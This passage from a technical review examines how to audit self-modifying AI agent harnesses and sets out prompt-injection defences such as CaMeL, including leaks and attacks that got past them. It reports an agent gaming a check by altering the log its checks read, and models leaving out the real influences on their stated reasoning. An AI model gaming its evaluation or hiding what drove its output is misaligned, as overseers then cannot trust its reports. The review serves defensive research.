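People can also attach a rationale to the wrong code. Zhang and colleagues print the suggestions and code for two agents, 6 and 24. The suggestion printed for agent 6 is to add a command that replaces one exact piece of text, but that command appears in agent 24's code. The suggestion printed for agent 24 is to allow edits by line or token, which agent 6's code does. The two suggestions were almost certainly swapped. Agent 24 scored 40.5% and agent 6 scored 23.3%, so someone who read the suggestions without the code would credit the wrong idea with the better result.

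Even a rationale that matches its code may leave out what led the model to write that code. Stated reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what drove the output. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note that suggests an answer, and select the cases in which the hint changes the model's answer. Faithful reasoning would mention the hint in those cases. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran this test on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that the models usually did not mention the hint.

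That is a reason to be wary of design rationales, but it doesn't apply directly, because a hint test has one known influence, while an agent's design involves dozens of choices, some of which may have no particular reason. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports experiments that reran prompts that had led to breakthroughs during a search. The models almost never reproduced the original program exactly, but the new program typically recovered a substantial part of its score. A reader who asks why an agent makes five drafts instead of four may be looking for a reason that never existed, as can also happen with code written by people.

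A closer test would be to change the meta agent's thought, have it write the code again, and check whether the code changed to match. Neither the ADAS paper nor the Darwin Gödel Machine paper includes such a test. He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine tested whether the changes worked, which is a different question because a change can fail even if the agent made it for the reason it gave.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes a case in which a model's rationale for changing its code was wrong. In the paper's system, a model works on a batch of tasks, reads the records of its runs and then edits its own harness. GPT-5.6 Luna added code that deleted old messages when a conversation grew long. This removed information the model needed, so its runs became longer. Luna took the longer runs as a sign that it was repeating useless attempts,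 and over three rounds it cut the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. In tasks that involved a user, the harness could delete the user's requests. Luna's final harness scored 9.2 points below the 49-line program it had started from.

Luna's explanation fitted the edit and may well have caused it, so the explanation could have passed a faithfulness check. The run records showed the mistake.

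A rationale can still help a reader who checks the code against it. The ADAS comment about assigning each sub-problem to a specialised expert is inaccurate, but comparing it with the code reveals a bug that would be harder to see without a statement of what the code was meant to do.

### How much does the code grow?

Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's logic uninterpretable, but they don't measure complexity. Readers can use the line numbers in the changes published for the Darwin Gödel Machine to work out how much the files grew. Xu reports line counts directly.

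| Search | Part of the harness | Lines at the start | Lines at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, best SWE-bench agent | Main file | 203 | 347 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, best Polyglot agent | Main file | 188 | At least 452 |
| Xu, GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole harness | 49 | 524 |

Six changes to the SWE-bench agent added a net 308 lines to three program files, not counting tests, or about 51 lines per change. At that rate, 100 successive changes would add around 5,000 lines. Nobody knows whether the rate would hold, and the three changes to the main file added 73, 41 and 30 lines, so growth there was slowing.

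A programmer can easily read 347 lines, so the warning had not come true for this agent. Added code can also improve an agent. Xu's starting harness had no time limit on commands and no way to shorten long outputs, and most of the mechanisms the models added first addressed problems like these. Length also depends heavily on the model. After five rounds with the same starting code and the same limits on new code, four models' harnesses ranged from 221 to 1,086 lines.

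Some of the growth is of little use, though. Xu introduced the limits after early runs in which the harness accumulated patterns that worked only for individual tasks. Van Stein and Kotthoff found that models tend to write more complex code when prompted repeatedly, and that this sometimes makes the algorithm perform worse. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) describes the same tendency in a search for parts of equation-finding algorithms. It reports that controlling excess code made the evolved code both easier to interpret and more effective, so there isn't always a trade-off between the two.

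Asking agents for clean code may not be enough to keep it clean. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of model-written code, describes the *SlopCodeBench* experiments, in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs. The programs became wordier and their structure got worse in most runs. Instructions about quality improved the initial code, but it then degraded just as fast as without them.

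The published Darwin Gödel Machine changes contain small examples of all three common flaws:

- **A redundant step.** After choosing its final solution, the SWE-bench agent runs the regression tests again. It writes the score to a log and does nothing else with it.
- **An unnecessary conditional.** A loop checks at the start of each round whether it has enough candidate solutions, and also checks this in the middle of the round. Removing the second check would not change how many it collects.
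- **Duplication.** The Polyglot agent stores error messages, test details and running time in one record, then copies all three into new fields of another record that already contains the first.

The SWE-bench agent also has a "system_message" input that has no effect, because the function that receives it always replaces the value before using it. None of this is dangerous, but a careful reader has to trace each piece to confirm that. These examples come from only the two best agents, so they don't show what share of evolved code is unused.

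### How well do people understand model-written code?

Models now write much ordinary software too. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent in February 2025. If people learn how a program works mainly by writing it, fewer people now have that knowledge.

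In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone, produced another with a chat model, and only read the task description for a third. The researchers then planted faults, such as a plus changed to a minus, and asked participants to find them in all three methods. The times below are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for the task and the participant's experience.

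| Code | Faults found | Time per fault | Wrong markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 2.4% |
| Produced with a model | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | 12.7% |

Participants needed about 22% less time per fault in code they had written alone than in code they had produced with a model, though this difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). They needed 52% less time in code they had produced with a model than in code they had not seen before. So taking part in the work seems to have mattered more than typing the code oneself.

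An auditor of a search is in the position of someone with unseen code. If an agent had three faults, and the auditor found each with a probability of 66.9% independently of the others, the chance of missing at least one would be

$$1 - 0.669^3 \approx 70\%$$

It would be about 31% for someone who had written the code alone. Real audits are probably harder, because these participants had a few lines of code and a description of its purpose, and they knew it contained faults.

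However, the experiment may exaggerate how much writing the code helps people find faults in it. The researchers planted the faults after the participants had finished, and participants said they recognised 59% of the faults they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in model-assisted code. If a search records the lineage of its programs, people can find such changes by comparing two versions line by line. Remembering the original doesn't help with mistakes that were there from the beginning, and an author may be worse than a stranger at noticing those.

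The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of having a model write the code. In two of the three tasks, a model wrote the unseen program too, and the researchers don't compare unseen programs written by people with those written by models. One participant said that human-written code was easier to understand and gave the unseen program as an example, but a model had written it.

Participants often failed to notice how much less they understood. Before searching for faults, 18 of 33 reported understanding the code they had produced with a model as well as the code they had written alone. They also didn't obviously test the model's code more thoroughly, even though using the model had cut their average programming time from almost 25 minutes to about 14.5. Ten later said they had checked the generated code only superficially.

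Oertel and colleagues also summarise related experiments. Shen and Tamkin tested 52 developers who were learning a Python library, and those with AI assistance scored lower on a quiz afterwards. Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website, and those who used a coding agent remembered and understood their own code much less well than those who used a chatbot. But a study of 21 people found no major difference in understanding with and without AI. These experiments mostly measure what people learn while working with a model, not how well they can review someone else's program.

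Beginners often fail to understand model-written code, even when they know what it is for. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) reports that students understood model-written programs in only 52 of 160 tasks. When they had correctly understood the prompt, they still failed to understand the code 58% of the time. All the programs came from a model, and half were incorrect, so we can't tell from this result whether the students would have done better with human-written code. Professional auditors should do better than beginners.

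There is little other evidence. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that few studies of model-written code involve people. An experiment could answer the question by giving reviewers unfamiliar programs, some written by people and some by models, without telling them which were which. The programs would be matched for length and purpose and contain the same faults.

### Does a model reviewer share the author's blind spots?

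Models can read far more code than people can, and the best auditors in the September 2026 study of harness tampering found most of the planted edits. But a model that reviews code may tend to miss the same things as the code's author or another reviewer.

Suppose two reviewers each miss a fraction $m$ of faults, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. The fraction that both miss is

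$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

If two reviewers each miss 25% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss about 6%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they miss about 16%, and if they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer finds no additional faults. The same reasoning applies to an author that checks its own work.

The function that mishandles test files shows what this can look like. The coding agent that wrote it also wrote its tests, and the test for an attempt that changes only test files uses a path starting with "tests/". The function passes, but the test relies on the same assumption it does. A different author might have made that assumption too, so this is only an illustration.

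In a broader test, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 coding agents on 55 software problems. The agents used two Claude models, with three kinds of feedback and five runs of each combination. On average, an agent failed 35.6% of the problems. If the agents had failed independently, at least half of them would have failed together on about four problems. Instead, at least half failed together on 23 problems, including some that all 30 failed.

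Shared blind spots could explain why the agents failed together, but so could the difficulty of the problems, since human programmers would also fail together on the hardest ones. The agents were solving problems, not reviewing code, and they all came from one company. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues leave open whether the failures of models from different companies would overlap less. Van Stein and Kotthoff found that different models write dissimilar code, which makes less overlap plausible, but models with different styles could still make the same mistakes.

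Models that write code and models that review it may well share a bias toward length. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites evidence that training on human preferences rewards longer answers, and that models acting as judges are also biased by length. Neither finding comes from a direct study of code quality. If both apply to code, a model that writes more than it needs to could get a good readability score from another model because of the extra length. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* cites more encouraging work, in which some model judges' scores correlated well enough with people's that models might replace human evaluators in certain software tasks.

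*Ouroboros*, which describes a self-modifying agent, lists among its limitations the risk that model reviewers "can share blind spots with the agent". In Xu's experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its notes that a second check in the same session tends to repeat the reasoning of the first. It changed its harness so that, in tasks without a user, the final review starts in a new conversation with only the original task and the files. This removes the earlier reasoning, but the reviewer is still the same model. Xu didn't test the change separately, so it's unclear how much it helped.

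A program that doesn't use a model can also act as a reviewer. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues drafted their paper with AI assistance and checked its proofs in Lean, a program that verifies formal mathematics. They had conjectured that picking the best answer from several agents could beat the best single agent's limit, but when they tried to formalise this in Lean, they found a counterexample they had missed. They note that Lean can't check whether their assumptions describe real agents.

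## Which design choices make automatically designed agents easier to audit?

The best-supported design choices let an auditor rule out some behaviour regardless of what the model writes. The clearest example is an interpreter that blocks forbidden tool calls. Such rules also stop agents from completing many ordinary tasks, and they cover only behaviour that somebody thought to forbid.

| Design choice | What an auditor can establish | Main cost |
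|---|---|---|
| Build workflows from typed parts | Each part gets the kind of input it expects | The search can express fewer designs |
| Enforce rules while the agent runs | Forbidden tool calls don't happen | The agent completes fewer ordinary tasks |
| Keep the evaluator and the records out of the agent's reach | Known code produced the score and the log | Storage, and limits on how people write the harness |
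| Add safety tests to the search's score | How the agent behaved on those tests | The tests stop being independent evidence |
| Test again after harness changes | The results apply to the version in use | Repeated testing |
| Prove properties of the harness | The property holds for every possible model reply | Someone has to state the property and its assumptions |

### Workflows that a program can check before they run

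*MermaidFlow* (2025) describes a search restricted to graphs in Mermaid, a text language for drawing diagrams. Each node has one of six types. One type writes code from a description, for example, another tests code, and another combines several solutions. The type fixes what kind of input a node takes and what kind of output it gives. The search can insert a node $v$ between nodes $a$ and $b$ only if

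$$\text{out}(a) = \text{in}(v) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{out}(v) = \text{in}(b)$$

A checking program rejects graphs that break the rules, including those with cycles or disconnected parts, and the model then writes a new one. With GPT-4o mini, more than 90% of attempts produced valid Python, compared with about 50% for AFlow, which edits code directly.

The restriction didn't hurt performance. On two maths and two programming benchmarks, MermaidFlow averaged 80.8, AFlow 78.7 and ADAS 73.7. But a single model call already averaged 72.9, so these tasks may not need the kinds of workflow the restriction excludes. A graph without cycles can't express "repeat until the critic approves". It would have to include all five rounds of the self-reflection agent as separate steps, and the agent would run all five every time. Hu and colleagues chose to search in code to avoid limits like this.

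MermaidFlow describes its evolution as "safety-constrained" in its subtitle, but the constraints concern structure. They would allow the AFlow workflow that lost most of its model's refusals, which had three calls that wrote code and one that combined the results. Types would also do little about the ARC agent's scrambled feedback if the type is just "text", because scrambled text has the same type.

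The program checks the graph before GPT-4o mini translates it into Python, so the check doesn't cover the code that runs. The paper calls this translation reliable and shows an example, but an auditor who wants to be sure has to compare the graph with the code. An ordinary program could probably do the translation instead, since each node type corresponds to a known Python call.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports a field audit with findings in far fewer iterations of AFlow than of ADAS. This is weak evidence for restricting the search, because the auditing model also had less new code to read for AFlow, and the runs came from different papers with different tasks. A fair comparison would run the same search on the same tasks with and without the restriction.

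### How CaMeL enforces a rule

In a *prompt injection*, the model follows instructions contained in text that the agent should only read, such as an email. Someone who reads the harness can see that the agent shows emails to the model, but not whether the model will follow instructions in them.

CaMeL, a defence that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, doesn't depend on the model resisting such instructions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain it with a plan for sending Bob a message. In outline:

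```
messages = read_channel("general")
email = extract("Bob's email address", messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

1. **Plan.** A model reads the user's request and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't seen the messages in the channel, so nothing in them can add a step.
2. **Read.** An interpreter runs the plan. It labels the messages with where they came from and who may read them.
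3. **Extract.** A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address. The address keeps the labels of the messages.
4. **Check.** Before sending anything, the interpreter gives the tool call, its arguments and their labels to a *policy*, a short Python function that allows or denies the call.

If an attacker has posted a false address for Bob, the second model may well return it. But a policy that accepts only trusted recipients blocks the message, because the address comes from an untrusted source. The policy would also block a correct address from the same source, which is why CaMeL fails at many ordinary tasks.

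The guarantee has a simple form. Let $F$ be the set of forbidden actions. For every record $h$ of what has happened so far and every model reply $y$,

$$\text{act}_C(h, y) \notin F$$

where $\text{act}_C$ is the code's translation of a reply into an action. The model's probabilities don't appear in this statement, so a forbidden action has probability zero with any model. Reading a plan alone can't establish this, because the reader doesn't know what address the second model will return.

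An auditor still has to check the interpreter and the policies, but these stay the same while models write thousands of different plans. The policies need particular care because the guarantee in designs of this kind depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete (*SPA*, 2026).

### What does the guarantee cost?

AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests whether agents can do office, banking and travel tasks while resisting prompt injections. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded in a full run of an adapted version of CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the paper's own system. CaMeL's task score depends heavily on the set-up, as it completed 49 of 97 in a run by Nikolaou and colleagues with Claude Haiku 4.5.

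Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, isolated the cost of the policies by switching them off. These are the shares of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Model | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |

With policies on, CaMeL blocked the attack in every run that finished. But enforcement reduces task performance in both CaMeL and TypeGuard, which uses the type system of the programming language Haskell to enforce similar rules. TypeGuard's score on a set of Slack tasks fell from 15 out of 21 to 8. Some tasks are impossible under a strict rule. For example, an agent can't pay the bill in a text file without letting the contents of an untrusted file determine a payment.

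Keeping the planning model away from untrusted text provides much of the protection even without policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed a step that a normal plan for that task would never contain. But a model can write a plan that removes this protection. When asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, with policies off, the planning model wrote a loop that could run whichever tool the file named. An attacker who controlled the file could therefore choose the tool, and two attacks succeeded this way. A person who read the plan could have seen the danger, and the policies would have limited the damage if nobody had read it.

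Plans also become harder to read when the agent's environment is less predictable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Because the planning model can't see the screen, it has to plan a response to everything that might appear there. The average plan grew from 52 lines on AgentDojo to 213, with about 40 branches. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

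An attacker who can't add a step to such a plan may still be able to choose a branch. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent was still following the plan. It is hard to write a policy for this case because a click may close a window or delete a file, depending on where it lands.

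### Leaks that the labels miss

CaMeL's labels don't catch every way that information can travel. Garby and colleagues describe a program like this one, in which the bank balance is secret:

```
a = True
b = True
if balance > 1000: a = False
if a: b = False
if b: send_email("outsider", "rich")
```

If the balance is above 1,000, $a$ becomes false, so the fourth line leaves $b$ true and the email goes out. Otherwise, $a$ stays true, $b$ becomes false and no email goes out, so the outsider learns whether the balance is above 1,000. CaMeL would block the email if the condition on the last line were the balance itself. But it labels a variable as secret only when it runs a line that changes that variable. When the email goes out, the fourth line has not changed $b$, so CaMeL treats $b$ as public.

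The other leak they found is outside the interpreter. CaMeL runs inside a Python loop that retries after a failure, and the labels don't cover that loop. Seeing whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

Labels can also get lost between agents. If one agent writes a tool's result into another agent's instructions, the result becomes ordinary text that the second agent trusts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) proposes passing such values separately from the instructions, with their labels attached. This could matter for workflows found by search, which often pass text between several roles.

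*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also tracks risk labels across agents, but uses a model to assign some of them. Averaged over four benchmarks, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 69.3% to 12.7% while still completing about 90% of benign tasks. The success rate rose to between 19% and 32% when the researchers disguised the attacks with known jailbreaking methods. Using a model to assign labels makes the defence more flexible, but an auditor can no longer say that a forbidden action is impossible.

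### Checking every path through a plan

CaMeL's policies look at one tool call at a time, and some rules concern the order of steps. For example, an agent that handles security alerts might need approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks such rules before the plan starts. It translates the plan into a finite set of states and gives them to a *model checker*, a program that examines every path through the states. The approval rule is

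$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{isolate} \Rightarrow \text{approval requested})$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state on every path". If some path breaks the rule, the model checker prints that path, and the planning model gets a chance to repair the plan.

This works because CaMeL's restricted Python has no open-ended loops. Rice's theorem rules out a checker for all programs, but not one for programs this restricted. CaMeLoT treats every loop as if it could stop or continue after each round, so it may reject a safe plan, but it won't miss a violation that happens only after many rounds.

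CaMeLoT could express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo tools. The other six depend on facts that nobody knows before the run, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. In a separate test, the researchers wrote seven unsafe variants of a security plan. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This gap was expected because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

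A rule of this kind would also catch a fault in the ARC agent. The rule would require the agent to try each program on the examples before returning it, which the agent's last stage fails to do. But ADAS agents use unrestricted Python, so someone would first have to rewrite the agent or limit what the search can write. In the experiments with CaMeL and CaMeLoT, a model or the researchers wrote each plan for a single task, and none of the plans was a harness found by a search.

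### Keeping the evaluator and the records out of reach

Evaluators that the agent can't edit are already common. In Xu's experiments with self-editing harnesses, a fixed program ran the tasks and a separate check rejected any edit outside the harness. Xu also limited the editing model's network access and scanned the run records for cheating. For real use, Xu recommends keeping safeguards outside the harness and reviewing the evolved code first.

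A protected evaluator lets an auditor establish which code computed the score, but not whether the score measures what it should. Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine changed the log read by the functions that checked for invented tool calls, without changing the functions themselves. To prevent this, the agent must also be unable to change the program that writes the log. If a fixed outer program had run the tools and recorded each call, agent 114 could have reformatted its own log without affecting the score.

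In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) builds the agent around its log. His system, ActiveGraph, records every model call, tool result and rule change as an event in an append-only log. Each event has a number, a time, the name of the component that produced it, and usually a pointer to the event that caused it. The agent's working state is the result of applying all the events in order. In an example run that researched three companies for an investor, 103 model calls and 48 tool calls produced 671 events. A reader can trace each claim in the final memos to the model call that produced it.

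The log also makes runs repeatable, even though a model can reply differently to the same request. ActiveGraph stores every model reply under a key computed from the full request, and replaying a run uses the stored replies instead of calling the model again. In strict mode, ActiveGraph reruns the agent's code and stops at the first event that differs from the original run.

Strict replay would probably expose the ARC agent's scrambled feedback. The replayed request wouldn't match the recorded one, so the replay would stop at the call where the word order differed. Strict replay wouldn't catch a fault that occurs the same way in every run, such as the agent's failure to test its final program.

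People can also branch a run. If they change one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, only the steps from 150 onwards need new replies, because the earlier ones come from the log. Nakajima suggests testing self-modifications this way, by applying a change in the branch and comparing the outcome with that of the original run. He says he did not evaluate this use, and he reports no test of whether people find faults faster with such a log. The failure-attribution results give some reason to expect a benefit, since diagnosis got worse when the inputs to model calls were missing.

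The design also has drawbacks. ActiveGraph has no main script that sets the order of steps. Each component reacts to certain changes and may trigger others, so the workflow is easy to reconstruct after a run but hard to predict from the code. Long logs use more storage and take longer to replay. A replay can show that a tool sent an email, but it can't undo the sending.

### Adding safety to the score

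A search that measures only performance can lose safety properties that don't affect performance. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) made an early proposal to include safety tests among the benchmarks and validate each new agent before it can modify the next one.

In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) searched for agent scaffolds using both capability and safety. They report that in "blue" mode, safety benchmark scores rose by an average of 79.4% while capability stayed the same or improved. In "red" mode, the search produced scaffolds that were easy to attack as it improved capability, so a rising capability score does not show that an agent has stayed safe.

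*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents that write code. Each harness got one score for passing functional tests and another for withstanding known exploits. Searching for functionality alone improved security only slightly. Searching for both beat earlier methods by more than 10% on the SecRepoBench and BaxBench benchmarks. The security score measures the code that the agent writes, not whether the agent itself is safe to run.

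How a search combines the two scores affects what it finds. Suppose one harness scores 95% on functionality and 50% on security, and another scores 70% on both. The first has the higher average, but Yu and colleagues choose the final harness by its worse score, so they would pick the second. During the search, they also keep several harnesses with different trade-offs.

Two good averages don't guarantee that individual answers are both functional and secure. If a harness has functionality $f$ and security $s$, the share $j$ of answers with both properties can lie anywhere in the range

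$$\max(0,\, f + s - 1) \;\le\; j \;\le\; \min(f, s)$$

With 70% on each, that is between 40% and 70%. Yu and colleagues therefore report the joint rate as well.

A harness that refuses every request passes any safety test that counts only refusals. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a search that rejects safety gains that come from failing tasks. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adjusts an agent's instructions for each request and returns to the original run if no alternative stays within its limits on how far important scores may fall.

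If a search selects agents by how they handle 160 malicious requests, it may find a harness that recognises the wording of those requests but does nothing about others. The safety score would then rise for the same reason that agent 114's score rose. *Evolution Under Fire* evolves new attacks after the search has done well on a fixed benchmark. Yu and colleagues hide the exploits from the agent while it works and keep separate tasks for the final evaluation. An auditor should want at least one safety test that played no part in the search, and should treat the test that guided the search as weaker evidence.

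None of this makes the code easier to read. A search for both performance and safety can still produce a harness that nobody understands. Yu and colleagues let their search rewrite almost the entire harness.

### When should an agent be tested again?

Many rules for AI self-improvement depend on whether anyone has retrained the model. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that checking for retraining isn't enough. Current safety frameworks test models inside good scaffolds, but they schedule new assessments around training, so a scaffold that changes between assessments may go unexamined.

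Their argument starts from an agent that revises its work in rounds. Let $V_0$ be the quality at the start, $B$ the highest quality it can reach, and $\eta_t$ the expected gain in round $t$. The gains can't add up to more than the room available:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le B - V_0$$

If $B$ stays fixed, the gains have to shrink towards zero, but rewriting the scaffold may raise $B$ without changing the model. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation and then use it in later rounds to check repairs that it couldn't check before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a fixed model sets some final ceiling, but the agent's abilities could still jump before reaching it, and an auditor who looked only at the model would see no change.

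It is still unclear how much scaffold changes expand what an agent can do. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to test this but don't run it. Researchers would keep the model fixed, add one capability to the scaffold at a time, and measure both the gain per round and how many tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results show that a new harness can triple a fixed model's score, but they don't separate the effects of individual capabilities.

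The case for retesting is stronger for safety than this argument about capability suggests, because an agent's behaviour can change a lot even if its maximum capability doesn't. *OpenART* (2026) describes attacks on 75 combinations of agent and model. The agent's design was still strongly associated with safety after the researchers controlled for the model and the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. A 2026 LessWrong post, *architecture matters for multi agent security*, reports experiments that varied the roles, connections and memory of multi-agent systems built on six models. Changing only the architecture could make the same model comply with a task it had refused, and the effects were hard to predict.

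A search can produce hundreds of harnesses, too many to assess each one fully. It makes more sense to run quick safety tests on every candidate and save the full assessment for the version that people will use. New tools or permissions are a good reason to repeat the full assessment. The permission-check experiments showed that changes to the surrounding service are also a good reason, even when the harness stays the same.

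### What can a formal proof cover?

Testing covers only the cases someone tries, while a formal proof can cover every possible case. For example, a proof about ordinary software might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

A harness is ordinary software too, so similar proofs are possible for it. Garby and colleagues wrote an agent interpreter in Lean and proved that it satisfies *noninterference*, which roughly means that secret data can't change the probability of anything an outsider sees, except whether the program finishes. The proof covers every program in their language, including code that a model writes during the run, so it rules out leaks like the one through $a$ and $b$. In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about twice as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, and it resisted all but two of 1,296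 attacks.

Both successful attacks involved the same request, to pay a bill described in a text file, after the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different bill. The agent can do such tasks only because the language has a command, "endorse", that marks an untrusted value as trusted. The proof doesn't establish whether trusting the value is wise. But each exception appears in the plan as an explicit command, so an auditor can search for "endorse" and read those lines first.

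The same limit applies to any proof about a harness. A proof that holds for every possible model reply can't depend on whether a particular reply is right. For the ARC agent, such a proof could show that it never makes more than 41 model calls and, after a repair, that it never returns an untested program. It couldn't show that GPT-3.5 will find the hidden rule of a puzzle. Many tasks also lack a precise definition of a correct answer, which any proof of correctness would need.

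Proofs also depend on assumptions about the agent's surroundings. The programs that cached permission decisions could have been proved correct, given their assumption about version numbers. That proof would still have been valid after the service changed, even though the change made the programs unsafe. But the assumption would have been written in the proof, where the engineers who changed the service could have checked it.
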